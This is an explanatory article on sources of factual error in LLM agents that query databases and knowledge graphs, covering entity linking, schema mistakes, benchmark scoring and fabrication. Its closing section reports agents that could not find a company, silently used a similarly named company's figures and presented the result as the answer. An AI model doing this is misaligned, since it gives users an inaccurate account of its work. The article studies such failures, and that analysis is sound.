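# Sources of factual error in language model agents that query databases and knowledge graphs

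## How an agent answers a question from a database or knowledge graph

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model picks an action, such as a search, a calculation or a database query, and uses the result to pick the next one. Many are grounded agents, which answer factual questions by querying an external source of structured data and reporting the result. A sales figure or a list of publications then comes from a database instead of from what the model learned in training.

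Grounding removes one cause of false answers, since the model no longer has to remember the fact. But the agent may still look up the wrong person, misread a column name, or run a query that computes something slightly different from what the user wanted, and then report the result with full confidence. Such a false statement is a grounded error if the source held the correct data. In fabrication, by contrast, the stated value came from no source the agent consulted.

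### Tables, triples and schemas

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with one record per row and one attribute per column. The standard language for querying it is SQL. Suppose a table `papers` has the columns `title`, `author`, `venue` and `year`. This query counts the papers of one invented author at one conference:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM papers
WHERE author = 'M. Ortega' AND venue = 'ICSOFT';
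```

The first line names the table and what to return. The second keeps only the rows that meet both conditions. The comparison is literal, so if the table has "Ortega, M." in the author column, no row qualifies and the count is 0.

A knowledge graph has no tables. In the model that the web standards body W3C sets out in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, a graph is a set of triples, each with a subject, a predicate (the property) and an object. Two triples place one paper:

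```
paper17  authoredBy         ortega .
paper17  publishedInStream  icsoft .
```

Real graphs use long web-style identifiers, or IRIs, where this example has short words. The usual query language is SPARQL. Its basic unit, according to W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), is the triple pattern: a triple in which any of the three parts may be a variable. The query engine looks for every way of filling in the variables that matches the data. The same count then reads:

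```sparql
SELECT (COUNT(?paper) AS ?n)
WHERE { ?paper authoredBy ortega ; publishedInStream icsoft . }
```

Here `?paper` is the variable, and the semicolon attaches the second condition to the same paper.

To write either query one has to know what the source contains and under which names. A schema describes this: which tables, columns, classes and properties exist and how they connect. An ontology is a formal schema for a knowledge graph. It states the classes, their hierarchy, and for each property a domain (the type of thing that may stand as subject) and a range (the type that may stand as object). The computer science bibliography dblp has a published ontology, and in it dblp (2024) declares, among much else:

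```
authoredBy          domain: Publication    range: Creator
publishedInStream   domain: Publication    range: Stream
```

A Creator is a person or group. A Stream is a venue, such as a journal or a conference series.

Under W3C's *RDF Schema 1.1*, declaring a domain for a property means that anything with the property belongs to the stated class, but the standard leaves open whether or how an application should use that information. A query engine will therefore normally accept a query that puts a person where a venue belongs, and find no match. SQL is stricter about names and raises an error if a column does not exist, whereas a property missing from the graph matches nothing.

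### From a sentence to a query

Walter and Bast (2025), in *GRASP*, put the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" to Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The person or program writing the query must know that Wikidata records offices under property P39, that "governor of Ohio" is a single entity with its own identifier, not a combination of "governor" and "Ohio", and that the start and end of a term are stored in further properties attached to the statement. The query must also treat the end date as optional, because someone still in office has none. Language models tend to know the common query constructions, but Walter and Bast expect an unassisted model to invent an identifier and almost certainly get it wrong. Wikidata has 2.2 billion subjects, so memorising their identifiers is not a realistic solution.

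Systems for this task usually divide the work into four phases, which Zong, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Triad*, define as follows:

1. Question parsing turns the sentence into a rough structure of things and relations, e.g. "paper, written by, Ortega".
2. Linking replaces those words with identifiers from the source.
3. Query construction assembles the identifiers into an executable query.
4. Answer generation runs the query and produces the reply.

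The second phase has two tasks. Entity linking matches a name in the question to one identifier or stored value. Schema linking chooses the tables, columns or properties that correspond to the question's other words.

In Triad, later phases depend on earlier ones. For each name, a text search lists candidate entities, and the language model selects the two most likely. For relations, the system collects only properties attached to the selected entities, and the model again chooses two. This keeps the list short, but if an entity is wrong, its list of properties is wrong too. The model then writes a query template, the system fills it with the candidates and discards every version that returns nothing, and the model picks one of the remaining queries. If no workable query emerges, the model answers from its own knowledge, so the user still gets an answer, but it doesn't come from the data.

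### The agent loop

Triad goes through the phases in order and retries if it ends up with no result. Other agents interleave the phases, so they can run queries to explore the data well before they run one to answer the question. *SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent, modelled on how a human expert uses Wikidata. At each step, the model receives the full history, writes a short thought, and selects one of five actions. It can search Wikidata by text, open an entity's page, look at examples of a property in use, run a SPARQL query, or stop, which makes the last query the final answer. The result of each action is added to the history, and the agent can take at most 15 actions.

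A query in this loop can return rows, return nothing, fail with a syntax error, or time out after 60 seconds. The model can use any of these outcomes to decide what to do next. For a question about which instruments people at the University of Washington School of Music play, the agent first wrote the whole query at once, using an identifier it had made up and never checked. That query failed, so the agent tried simpler ones, opened an entity's page, found the mistake and wrote a correct query, after 13 actions in all.

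The recovery depended on a visible failure. A wrong query that returns something plausible gives the agent no such prompt.

### Ten calls over the DBLP graph

*KGVoyager* (Wisam and Li, 2026) traces a successful run from start to finish. The agent needs only a query endpoint, an address that accepts SPARQL queries. It repeatedly thinks, acts and observes, using three groups of tools for search, exploration and execution. In this run, it was asked how many papers Jake Grozdanovski has published in the International Conference on Software and Data Technologies (ICSOFT), with the DBLP graph as its source. It reached the answer, 1, after ten tool calls.

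The right-hand column below lists mistakes that dblp's schema makes possible but the agent did not make. Each would have produced a valid query that returned a number.

| Call | What the agent did | Wrong choice that still yields a number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched classes for "author", found `Creator` | `AmbiguousCreator`, a stand-in for several people of one name: counts papers whose true authors dblp has not determined |
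| 2 | Searched classes for "paper", found `Publication` | `Article`, which means a journal article: as a condition in the query, it drops ordinary conference papers |
| 3 | Searched classes for "conference", found `Conference` | `Series`, a series of book volumes: counts papers from a book series |
| 4 | Searched properties for "author", found `authoredBy` | `editedBy`: counts volumes the person edited |
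| 5 | Searched properties for "published", found only journal and book properties | Settling for `publishedInBook`, whose values are text: never matches the conference's identifier, so 0 |
| 6 | Looked up the conference, found `icsoft` | A related or similarly named conference: counts papers there |
| 7 | Looked up the person, found record `9368` | A namesake: counts that person's papers |
| 8 | Inspected the links of `icsoft`, found `publishedInStream` | `relatedStream`, which connects venues to venues: 0 |
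| 9 | Searched again, confirmed that the property runs from Publication to Stream | None: this call checks call 8 |
| 10 | Ran the count with both conditions, got 1 | Omitting a condition: counts all the author's papers, or all the conference's |

Nine of the ten calls could therefore have led to a false count, partly because the question asked for a single total. A plain `COUNT` over a pattern that matches nothing returns 0, whether the author has no papers at the conference or the query could never have matched any. If the question had asked for a count per year, the query would have needed a `GROUP BY` clause. As *SPARQL Grouping and Aggregation with no matches* explains, such a query returns no rows when nothing matches, and an empty table is easier to recognize as a problem than a 0.

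Some of these errors are also harder to notice than others. An agent that gets a count of 0 may check its work again. If it has instead chosen the wrong person with the same name, and that person has three ICSOFT papers, it has no reason to check, because the query is well formed, the property is correct, and 3 is a plausible count.

The agent was probably most at risk of error in call 5. The search for "published" did not return the property it needed, but did return others similar enough to be mistaken for it. Until June 2024, the graph named venues only as text. dblp (2024) then added venues as entities, with `publishedInStream` to link papers to them, and the older text properties stayed in the schema. The same extension explains the risk of error in call 3. A paper may link both to the conference that accepted it and to the book series that carries the proceedings, so counting papers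 in the series can give a correct count for the wrong venue.

The agent left the relation unspecified, inspected the conference's record, and checked what it found there before running the query. That last check used a call. KGVoyager instructs the model to verify a query before submitting it but also warns of heavy penalties for redundant calls, so the model has to judge which checks are worth making.

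### How benchmarks score an answer

Benchmarks pair each question with a gold query, the reference query whose result counts as the correct answer. Scoring compares the result of the agent's query with that of the gold query and ignores wording, since quite different queries can retrieve the same data. Execution accuracy, a common measure for SQL, is the share of questions on which the two results match, with no credit for a partial match.

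F1 does. Suppose the gold query returns four papers and the agent's query returns five, of which three are among the gold four. There are then three true positives (TP), two false positives (FP) and one false negative (FN). Precision, the share of returned items that are correct, is 3/5. Recall, the share of correct items that the agent returned, is 3/4. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6 / (6 + 2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

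Execution accuracy would give this answer zero. The benchmark's overall F1 is the average of the F1 scores for its questions, often reported on a scale of 0 to 100. A count can't earn partial credit because the result is a single value. If the gold result is 1, an answer of 2 scores 0, and so does an answer of 500.

When a result has several columns, the score can depend on the details of the formula. If a question asks for the most populous county in South Dakota, for example, an agent might return that county and its population. Liu and colleagues match results row by row and do not penalise extra columns, so this answer scores 1. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) instead flattens all values into one set before computing F1, so the population counts as a false positive and the score falls to 0.67. KGVoyager and GRASP use the row-by-row version.

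The gap between strict and lenient scoring can be large. On the test questions that Liu and colleagues built from real requests on a Wikidata forum, their agent reached an F1 of 45.3 but matched the gold result exactly on only 16.4% of questions. The same model, GPT-4o, scored an F1 of 3.9 when it wrote the query without the loop, so most of the agent's performance came from looking things up. Newer models do considerably better, though on different questions. With GPT-6 Sol, KGVoyager averaged 78.2 over four specialised benchmarks.

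These figures don't measure how often agents make false statements. An agent that gives up scores 0, just like one that confidently reports a wrong number, and giving up was the most common single cause in Wisam and Li's analysis of complete failures. The scores also compare query results rather than the text the user reads, so an agent can earn full marks for its query and then misstate the result.

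Some gold queries contain mistakes, and even correct ones are imperfect standards. *DBLP-QuAD* (Banerjee, Awale and colleagues, 2023) dates from when the graph still named venues as text, so an agent that uses the newer `publishedInStream` may lose marks for a defensible choice. The benchmark also excludes every question whose query returned an empty result. Liu and colleagues likewise kept only forum requests with non-empty results, and Walter and Bast leave out questions whose gold result is empty. These evaluations therefore largely lack questions whose correct answer is "there are none", except where the answer is a count or a yes or no.

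## Errors made with the data at hand, and how they differ from fabrication

When an agent states something false, it may have misused correct data, repeated a mistake already in the data, or made the value up. A low benchmark score doesn't distinguish these causes, which need different fixes. For example, a better query can still return a wrong record, and an agent may still invent figures after the records are corrected.

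### What counts as a grounded error

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, classify the ways in which language model agents go wrong. From a review of 55 studies they drew 36 types of failure, which they group by the component involved, such as memory, planning or tools. Three types concern the knowledge base, the store of facts that an agent consults:

| Entry in the taxonomy | State of the source | What happens | Example |
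|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated Facts | Holds the correct information | The agent links the wrong entity, writes a flawed query or misunderstands the schema | A request for Argentine films brings back other things |
| Knowledge Base Poisoning | Contains faulty, outdated or planted content | The agent works properly and passes the error on | Fake peer feedback in a personnel system leads to an unfair performance review |
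| Knowledge Conflict | Several sources look valid but contradict each other | The agent has no way to choose between them | On who has won the most football World Cups, the model recalls Brazil, while retrieved documents name Argentina, Italy and Germany |

The name "Hallucinated Facts" is unfortunate, because the entry describes errors that come from "misusing structured knowledge rather than inventing information". Two entries later, Zhou and colleagues use the same name for invented information when they contrast knowledge conflict with hallucinated facts, which they describe as "fabricated without a factual basis".

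A grounded error is a false statement made when the agent could have queried a source that holds the correct data. "I could not find this" doesn't count because it isn't a false statement about the subject, but "the database has no such record" does count if the record is there. If the record is wrong, out of date or missing, the fault lies with the source, and the error is not a grounded one. The term also excludes cases where the agent has no permission to read the table with the answer, because it could not have queried that table.

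The definition of a grounded error does not specify its cause. Another entry in SHIELDA covers tools that return something other than what the agent requested, such as a PubMed search for papers from 2020 that returned papers from 2024. Zhou and colleagues list this under interfaces, separately from the knowledge base. But if the agent presents those papers to the user as work from 2020, and PubMed holds the right ones, the user has still received a grounded error.

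Whether a value is fabricated depends only on where it came from, and most errors made with the data at hand are not fabrications. For example, an agent that counts the papers of another author with the same name reports a real count of real records, and anyone who reruns the query will get the same number. However, an agent with the data at hand can still fabricate a value instead of looking it up.

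### Give me all Argentine films

The film request in the table comes from the tests of Triad, the four-phase system for answering questions over knowledge graphs. A toy graph with five Argentine works is enough to reproduce the problem:

```
nineQueens          type Film ;              country argentina .
theOfficialStory    type Film ;              country argentina .
manFacingSoutheast  type Film ;              country argentina .
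losSimuladores      type TelevisionSeries ;  country argentina .
hopscotch           type Novel ;             country argentina .
```

Each line holds two triples, one for the class of the work and one for its country. An agent might write this query:

```sparql
SELECT ?film WHERE { ?film country argentina . }
```

It reads like a request for films, but only because the variable has the name `?film`. Variable names have no effect on the result, and `?x` would do just as well. The only condition is the country, so the query returns all five works. The correct query adds a type constraint, a condition on the class:

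```sparql
SELECT ?film WHERE { ?film type Film ; country argentina . }
```

This query returns the three films. Measured against its results, the first query has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/3, so its F1 is 6 / (6 + 2 + 0) = 0.75, but its execution accuracy is zero. If the user had asked how many Argentine films there are, the agent would have answered 5 instead of 3.

All five rows are true. The graph records *Hopscotch* as Argentine and as a novel. The agent introduces the error by calling the rows "Argentine films", because it took the word "films" from the question and never checked it against the data. All five titles exist in the graph, so a check for existence alone would pass them. The query is an example of a silent failure because it reports success but returns results for a different question from the one the user asked.

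Zong and colleagues discuss the real case in their analysis of Triad's failures on QALD-9, a set of 150 questions over DBpedia, which is a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Triad did worse on QALD-9 than on either of its other two benchmarks. They name three main reasons:

| Reason | Share of failed cases | Example | What the system would have had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex syntax | 20% | Which countries have places with more than two caves? | Group the caves by country and set a condition on the size of each group |
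| Unexploited semantics | 17% | Give me all Argentine films. | Use the meaning of "films" to rule out everything else |
| Implicit reasoning | 5% | What are the names of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles? | Work out steps that the question leaves unstated |

Together these reasons cover 42% of the failures, and the table does not explain the other 58%. Zong and colleagues also do not list what Triad returned for the Argentine films. They write only that the meaning of "films" should have narrowed the candidates and removed unrelated answers.

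SHIELDA's version adds that the agent returns "unrelated media like documentaries and sports clips" because a type constraint is missing. Neither detail is in the original paper. The documentaries are an odd addition, since a documentary is normally a film.

The missing constraint is a plausible diagnosis. A worked example in Triad's prompt for question parsing turns "Which city's founder is John Forbes?" into a single triple with the variable `?city`, the relation "founder" and the name John Forbes. Nothing in that triple requires the answer to be a city. If the model treated "Argentine films" the same way, it would have produced the first query above. Triad's filter against empty results would not have stopped that query, because it returns too many results.

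Zhou and colleagues suggest three remedies for hallucinated facts, which are restricting the agent's output to what the schema permits, checking claims against several kinds of source, and assigning generation and verification to separate roles. For the third they cite Triad, the system that failed on the Argentine films.

### Where the usual kinds of hallucination leave these errors

Researchers often call both grounded errors and fabrications hallucinations, and they usually divide hallucinations in one of two ways. The older division comes from work on automatic summaries, where the model is given a document to summarize. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if the summary distorts information in the document, and extrinsic if it adds information that a reader could not infer from the document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of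 hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Saying in the summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, while adding a Chinese trial of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one.

The second division, between faithfulness and factuality, depends on what the output is judged against. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source, whether or not the source is right. Factuality is agreement with the real world. An error can be classified under both divisions, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that a factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic.

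Usage has since changed because a chatbot often has no document to be faithful to. *HalluLens* (2025) therefore keeps "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input but redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses where an error comes from with how it is judged.

For the five Argentine works, whether the error is extrinsic or intrinsic depends on what counts as the source. If the source is the query result, which contained only five titles, the error is extrinsic in the older sense, because the agent repeated the titles exactly and added only the word "films". If the source is the whole graph, the error is intrinsic, because the reply conflicts with the triple that identifies *Hopscotch* as a novel. It is a factuality error on either view. One could also call it unfaithful to the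 user's instructions, a subtype in a widely cited scheme that *HalluLens* summarises. The graph held the right answer, and one more condition in the query would have retrieved it, but none of these labels conveys that.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defines hallucination as a mismatch between the response and the evidence the model was supposed to use, while factuality is judged against an outside authority. For a grounded agent, that evidence is whatever the source holds on the user's question, which may differ from what the agent's query returned.

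Recent work classifies agents' errors as faithfulness errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types. In planning hallucination, the agent invents a premise and acts on it. In tool-use hallucination, it invents a tool or parameter, or passes an input that doesn't fit the task. In perception hallucination, it calls the tool correctly but misreads, omits or distorts the result. The missing type constraint belongs under tool use because the query doesn't fit the task, but that category also includes invented tools.

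Researchers who build text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into SQL, often use "hallucination" for errors in the query rather than the reply. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) follows a division that Qu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Schema-based hallucinations concern the database's structure or values, and logic-based ones concern how the query combines them, for instance through an unnecessary join. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) gives the example of a query on a nonexistent table, `ORDERS_SUMMARY`. The database rejects such a query, so the user is not misled unless the agent then makes something up. The paper distinguishes this error from queries whose names are all correct but whose logic is wrong. Those queries run and return a wrong result, and supplying the schema alone does not prevent them.

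Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, call this outcome "silent hallucination" and consider it arguably more dangerous than a visible error. They stress that silent hallucination differs in kind from inventing facts, but they also describe the model as fabricating column names and joins. Here, fabrication refers to the value that reaches the user, so a made-up column name counts as a mistake in the query.

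### The argument that grounding removes false statements

The case for grounding rests on four premises:

1. The source holds the correct answer to the user's question.
2. The query expresses that question in the source's own terms.
3. The agent reads the result correctly.
4. The reply states what the agent read.

If all four premises hold, the reply is true. The reasoning is sound, so the dispute can only be about how often the premises hold. In a grounded error the source is right by definition, so the fault must lie in the query, the reading or the report. Even if each premise held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81% (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

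There is good evidence that grounding helps. Zong and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone reached an F1 of 0.34 on LC-QuAD 1.0 (another DBpedia benchmark) and 0.25 on QALD-9. Within Triad, the same model reached 0.56 and 0.42. Some of the gain came from Triad's fallback to the model's own knowledge, but the system still scored 0.46 and 0.38 without it.

F1 scores on short answers don't show how many false statements a user would read. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring this with OKGQA, a benchmark of 850 open-ended questions, such as why Nixon resigned. The model answers each in a paragraph. For every question, the researchers collected the DBpedia triples within two steps of the entities it mentions and pruned them from about 8,200 to about 150 on average. A retrieval program then gave the model the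 material most similar to the question, as separate triples, paths through the graph, or a connected subgraph.

They scored the replies with two measures. FActScore splits a reply into single facts and checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia. SAFE has a language model search Google for evidence. Both give the share of facts that find support. For GPT-4o the results were:

| Material and method | FActScore | SAFE |
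|---|---|---|
| The question only | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| The question, with step-by-step reasoning | 54.3% | 80.1% |
| Wikipedia passages, with step-by-step reasoning | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Separate triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
| Paths | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Subgraph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

Graph data reduced the share of unsupported claims, but reasoning without data did not. With the best form of graph data, that share fell by a little under half on both FActScore and SAFE, although the remaining share was roughly a quarter on one and a tenth on the other. FActScore may overstate the benefit somewhat, because the graph, DBpedia, is drawn from Wikipedia and the replies were then checked against Wikipedia. SAFE is less open to that objection.

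So grounding reduced unsupported statements in this experiment but did not eliminate them. An unsupported statement is not necessarily false, especially as some of the questions ask for predictions or opinions. The scores also can't be used to tell whether an unsupported fact came from a misread triple or from the model's memory, because they compare the reply with Wikipedia or the web rather than with the triples the model received. Sui and colleagues rightly criticise ordinary accuracy scores for failing to separate wrong retrieval from fabrication, but their own measures don't separate them either. The model wrote no queries, so the study does not test the premise about the query.

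Sui and colleagues also tested what happens when the source is wrong, by swapping or replacing relations in the graph, reconnecting edges to the wrong entities, or deleting edges. When half of the edges were altered, replies based on triples or paths had a lower FActScore than replies from reasoning alone. Replies based on subgraphs were less affected. The researchers reasonably consider damage on that scale unlikely in a maintained graph such as Wikidata, but their result is an average over many facts in paragraph-long replies. A user who asks for one date depends on one triple, so even a graph that is 99% correct doesn't help if that triple is wrong.

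A query can fail to express the question because the model links names or properties to the wrong entries. In Triad, the model selected only about 70% of the correct entities and 53% of the correct relations. A query can also fail because the schema doesn't record what people in an organisation mean by their terms. Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the schema of a retail database and 100 questions about it. On a single attempt, the models got between 45.5% and 50.5% right. With four kilobytes of added notes on how to calculate the figures and interpret ambiguous terms, they got 67.7% to 68.7%. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, and they wrote the notes by hand for this dataset. An agent that could explore the data first might also need the notes less. Still, only the notes changed between the two tests,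 so many of the original failures must have come from meanings that the schema left out.

An agent can misread a result even when its query is correct. If a column gives sales in thousands and the agent overlooks this, it will understate them by a factor of a thousand. It may also mistake the first 100 rows of a longer result for the complete list. Qiu and colleagues describe such errors as perception hallucinations.

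An agent may retrieve the right value but reply with a different one learned in training. Triad's fallback is designed to answer from what the model learned in training, and benchmarks give it credit when the answer is right.

### Hard cases for the definition

An agent can reach a correct answer with a wrong query. If the toy graph contained only the three films, the query without a type constraint would return exactly those three. The reply would be true, so it would not be a grounded error, but it would be correct only by luck. If someone added a novel to the graph, the same query would return that too. Asking the agent the same question several times might not expose the flaw, since the query returns the same list each time.

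Even reference queries can depend on this kind of luck. In *Question Sparql*, a collection of DBpedia questions with their queries, the query for films with Tom Cruise requires each result to be a film. The query for "How many films did Hal Roach produce?" has no such condition and counts everything that lists him as producer. If any of those works is not a film, the gold count is too high, and an agent that adds the missing condition is marked wrong even though its answer is better.

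Sometimes an agent adds a true statement that the source lacks. Suppose it lists the three films and mentions that *Nine Queens* came out in 2000. The date is correct, but the toy graph has no dates. The statement is true, so it is not a grounded error, but it is fabrication because the date came from no source the agent consulted and the user has no record to trace it to. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such additions factual hallucinations and notes that they could improve a summary. But additions from outside the source are generally unreliable. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the extrinsic additions in the summaries it studied were wrong. Today's models store far more facts, but a reader still can't tell a date supplied from the model's memory from a retrieved one unless the agent marks it.

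A value that an agent invents after an empty result is a fabrication, and it may also be a grounded error. For example, an agent might look for a film's director, use the wrong property, get nothing back and name someone anyway. If the name is wrong and the graph holds the right one, the reply is both, and a better query could have prevented it. If the graph has no director for that film, the reply is only a fabrication. No query would have helped, so the agent should have said that it found nothing.

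When a question is ambiguous, it may be unclear whether the reply is false. "Argentine films" could mean films produced in Argentina, films set there or films by Argentine directors. Such terms are common in business data, where "region" may refer to the customer or to the store, and "last quarter" may count back from today or from the latest date in the database. SHIELDA has a separate entry for ambiguous goals, where the agent's plan is coherent but doesn't match what the user wanted.

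It seems reasonable to call this a grounded error only if the agent could have consulted something that settles the meaning, such as an earlier message or the company's written definition of revenue. Otherwise, the agent has picked one defensible reading, and the problem is that the user doesn't know which one. A reply that begins "Films with Argentina as their country of production" avoids this problem because it is true whichever meaning the user had in mind.

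## Linking a name to the wrong entity

An agent asked about Georgia has to find the record for Georgia before it can look anything up. Usually, a search program compares the name with the labels in the source and returns a short list of candidates, and the language model then chooses one.

If the search doesn't return the right record, any record the model chooses from the results will be wrong. The model may also choose the wrong record when the right one is in the results. In both cases, the rest of the query can be correct.

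### One name, two places

Suppose a user has been asking about trains from Tbilisi and then types "What is the highest point in Georgia?" The graph has two places with that name:

```
georgiaCountry  label "Georgia" ; type Country ; highestPoint shkhara .
georgiaState    label "Georgia" ; type USState ; highestPoint brasstownBald .
```

The agent searches for "Georgia". If the search tool returns only its best match and ranks the state first, the country is already lost. If the tool returns both, the agent needs the earlier mention of Tbilisi to choose between them, and an agent that considers only the latest question may pick the state. Both mistakes lead to the same query:

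```sparql
SELECT ?point WHERE { georgiaState highestPoint ?point . }
```

A user asks an agent for the highest point in Georgia, meaning the country. The agent's query returns one row, and it replies, "The highest point in Georgia is Brasstown Bald." That is true of the US state, but the country's highest mountain is Shkhara in the Caucasus. The reply is a grounded error because the graph contained the right triple and it was clear from the conversation which Georgia the user meant.

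As with the count for a namesake author, nothing in the result gives the agent a reason to check. The agent's answer also hides the mistake because it repeats the user's word, "Georgia", instead of describing the record. If the agent had written "the US state of Georgia", the user would have noticed the mistake.

An agent can avoid choosing by putting the name itself in the query:

```sparql
SELECT ?point WHERE { ?place label "Georgia" ; highestPoint ?point . }
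```

This returns two mountains, which is a warning when the question should have one answer. But if the user asks for a count, such as how many cities Georgia has, a query by name adds up the cities of both places and returns a single number with no such warning.

### When the search misses the right record

Zong and colleagues measured how many of the correct entities remained after each step in Triad, the four-phase system from 2024. The text search found 80.75% of them, and 70.5% remained after the model made its choice. The search lost more correct entities than the model did, and the model kept 87% of those it saw.

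Only 52.54% of the correct relations survived the model's choice, in part because wrong entities came with wrong lists of relations.

On QALD-9, keeping two candidate entities and two candidate relations instead of one of each raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.42, but adding a third relation lowered it to 0.38. A longer list is more likely to contain the right identifier, but it also produces more wrong queries to choose from.

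The list of candidates limits the final score, however good the model is. Pons, Bilalli and Queralt (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation*, calculated this limit for names in ordinary text, with up to ten candidates per name. On KORE, a set of short and deliberately ambiguous sentences, always making the best choice from the candidates would have given an F1 of 79.6. Their method, which used GPT-3.5, reached 71.8, so most of the shortfall came from the search for candidates. On a much larger set of web pages, the limit was 89.3 and the method reached 69.6, so choosing among the candidates lost more points than the search did.

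A search can miss a record because the user writes the name differently. Wisam and Li note that searches for abbreviations, alternative spellings and overly specific names may find nothing. Their agent, KGVoyager, first looks for the exact name among the members of one class. If that fails, it can try a broader term and rank the results by similarity of meaning, or run a slower search of all the text attached to each member. Because the search stays within one class, an agent that searches the wrong class will also miss the entity, as when it looks for the country of Georgia among US states.

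Searching a complete index of entities would avoid this, but an outsider often can't build one. Wisam and Li tried to build one on 28 public endpoints, using two query engines, Apache Jena and QLever. They also tried to build the much smaller index of classes that KGVoyager needs.

| Index | Endpoints where it worked, Jena | Endpoints where it worked, QLever |
|---|---|---|
| Every entity | 6 of 28 (21.4%) | 0 of 28 |
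| Classes only | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |

On QLever, the request for all entities exhausted the server's memory. DBLP's entity index has 140.9 million entries and takes up 21 GB, while its class index has 35 entries and takes up 2.7 KB.

These results apply to people who can reach a graph only through its endpoint. An organisation with its own copy of the graph can build the index from that copy, as Wisam and Li did for a graph about soil carbon.

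### Choosing something close to what the user meant

A model may give too much weight to the topic and too little to the name itself. Pons and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a basketball team playing in Phoenix, where GPT-3.5 linked "Phoenix" to the Phoenix Suns instead of the city. Their method corrected this error by making the model choose a class first, such as place or organisation, and then an entity within it. Over ten datasets, the method raised the average share of the attainable score, weighted by dataset size, from 75.4% to 81.1%.

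Filtering candidate entities by class depends on the graph classifying them correctly. DBpedia lists the chocolate bar Bounty as an architectural structure, so a model that correctly chooses a class for sweets will discard the right entity.

Pons and colleagues examined all 21 errors in two of the datasets. They attributed 12 to the model, five to ambiguous sentences, three to the graph and one to the answer key. GPT-4 correctly answered eight of the 12 cases that the model got wrong, so newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. A better model won't help with the ambiguous sentences, where it may be unclear from the text who or what the name refers to.

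Even a correct reading of the topic can lead to an entity that is too broad or too narrow. Hou, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking*, found this in DeepEL, a system that links names in text. GPT-4 first describes what each name refers to, and a search program uses the description and the original text to find up to ten candidates. GPT-4 then picks one, or none, and checks its choices against the other entities in the sentence. Apart from cases where they blame the answer key, they sort the errors into three types:

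| Error | Name in the text | DeepEL's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Moscow | Russia |
| Too narrow | Sony | Sony Music |
| No choice, although the right entity was on the list | Washington, D.C. | None |

Hou and colleagues say that the three types are about equally common but give no counts. Some of their labels are also debatable. For example, they class "Volkswagen" as too broad for "Volkswagen Group", although the brand is part of the group.

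The Sony error has been attributed to GPT-4's description, which focused on the company's artistic achievements and the musicians it had signed. But removing the descriptions lowered average F1 over ten datasets from 0.825 to 0.799, so they helped overall.

DeepEL doesn't write queries, but the same choice in a query would clearly produce a wrong answer. An agent that looks up revenue for Sony Music instead of Sony gets a real figure that is far too low. Checking the entity's class wouldn't help much, since both are companies.

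### Matching a word to a stored value

In SQL, the agent usually has to match a word to the value stored in a column. Suppose the `customers` table records California in three ways:

| Value in `state` | Customers |
|---|---|
| CA | 412 |
| California | 38 |
| Calif. | 5 |

The correct total is 455. A query with `WHERE state = 'CA'` returns 412, and one with `WHERE state = 'California'` returns 38. Because neither result is 0, the agent may not check it.

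The agent can find the candidates by listing the distinct values:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT state FROM customers;
```

The agent then has to choose every value that means California. This works for a column of states, but a column with a million company names is too long to read, so the agent has to search it and may miss the right spelling.

Agents sometimes guess the value a database uses for an entity instead of looking it up. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three models from 2025 on tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. In a database task with six questions, Granite 4 Small guessed that the code for a region was "SW". The query returned 0, and the model never checked why. Guessed values were also the main cause of Llama 4 Maverick's failures on that task.

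DeepSeek V3.1 was more careful. In a simpler task, it listed the stored region codes first in 27 of 30 runs. It got all 30 right, but the three where it didn't look were right because the question happened to use the stored spelling. It was less consistent on the six-question task. For example, it might check the status codes after getting a 0, but not the location codes when they caused the same problem.

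A model can choose wrongly even when it can see the values. In spreadsheet tasks, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes took "South" to include regions such as Southeast, which were separate in the data. That reading is reasonable, but it gave the wrong total.

### Replacing a company that isn't there

Sometimes none of the candidates is correct. In Roig's six-question task, a question could be about a company with no records in the database, and the expected answer was then 0. DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes searched for the company, correctly concluded that it was missing, and then used figures from a company with a similar name. Llama 4 Maverick did the same. In other runs, DeepSeek dropped the company from the query's conditions, so the result covered all companies.

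The model often mentioned the substitution in its reasoning, but a user who sees only the final number would not know about it.

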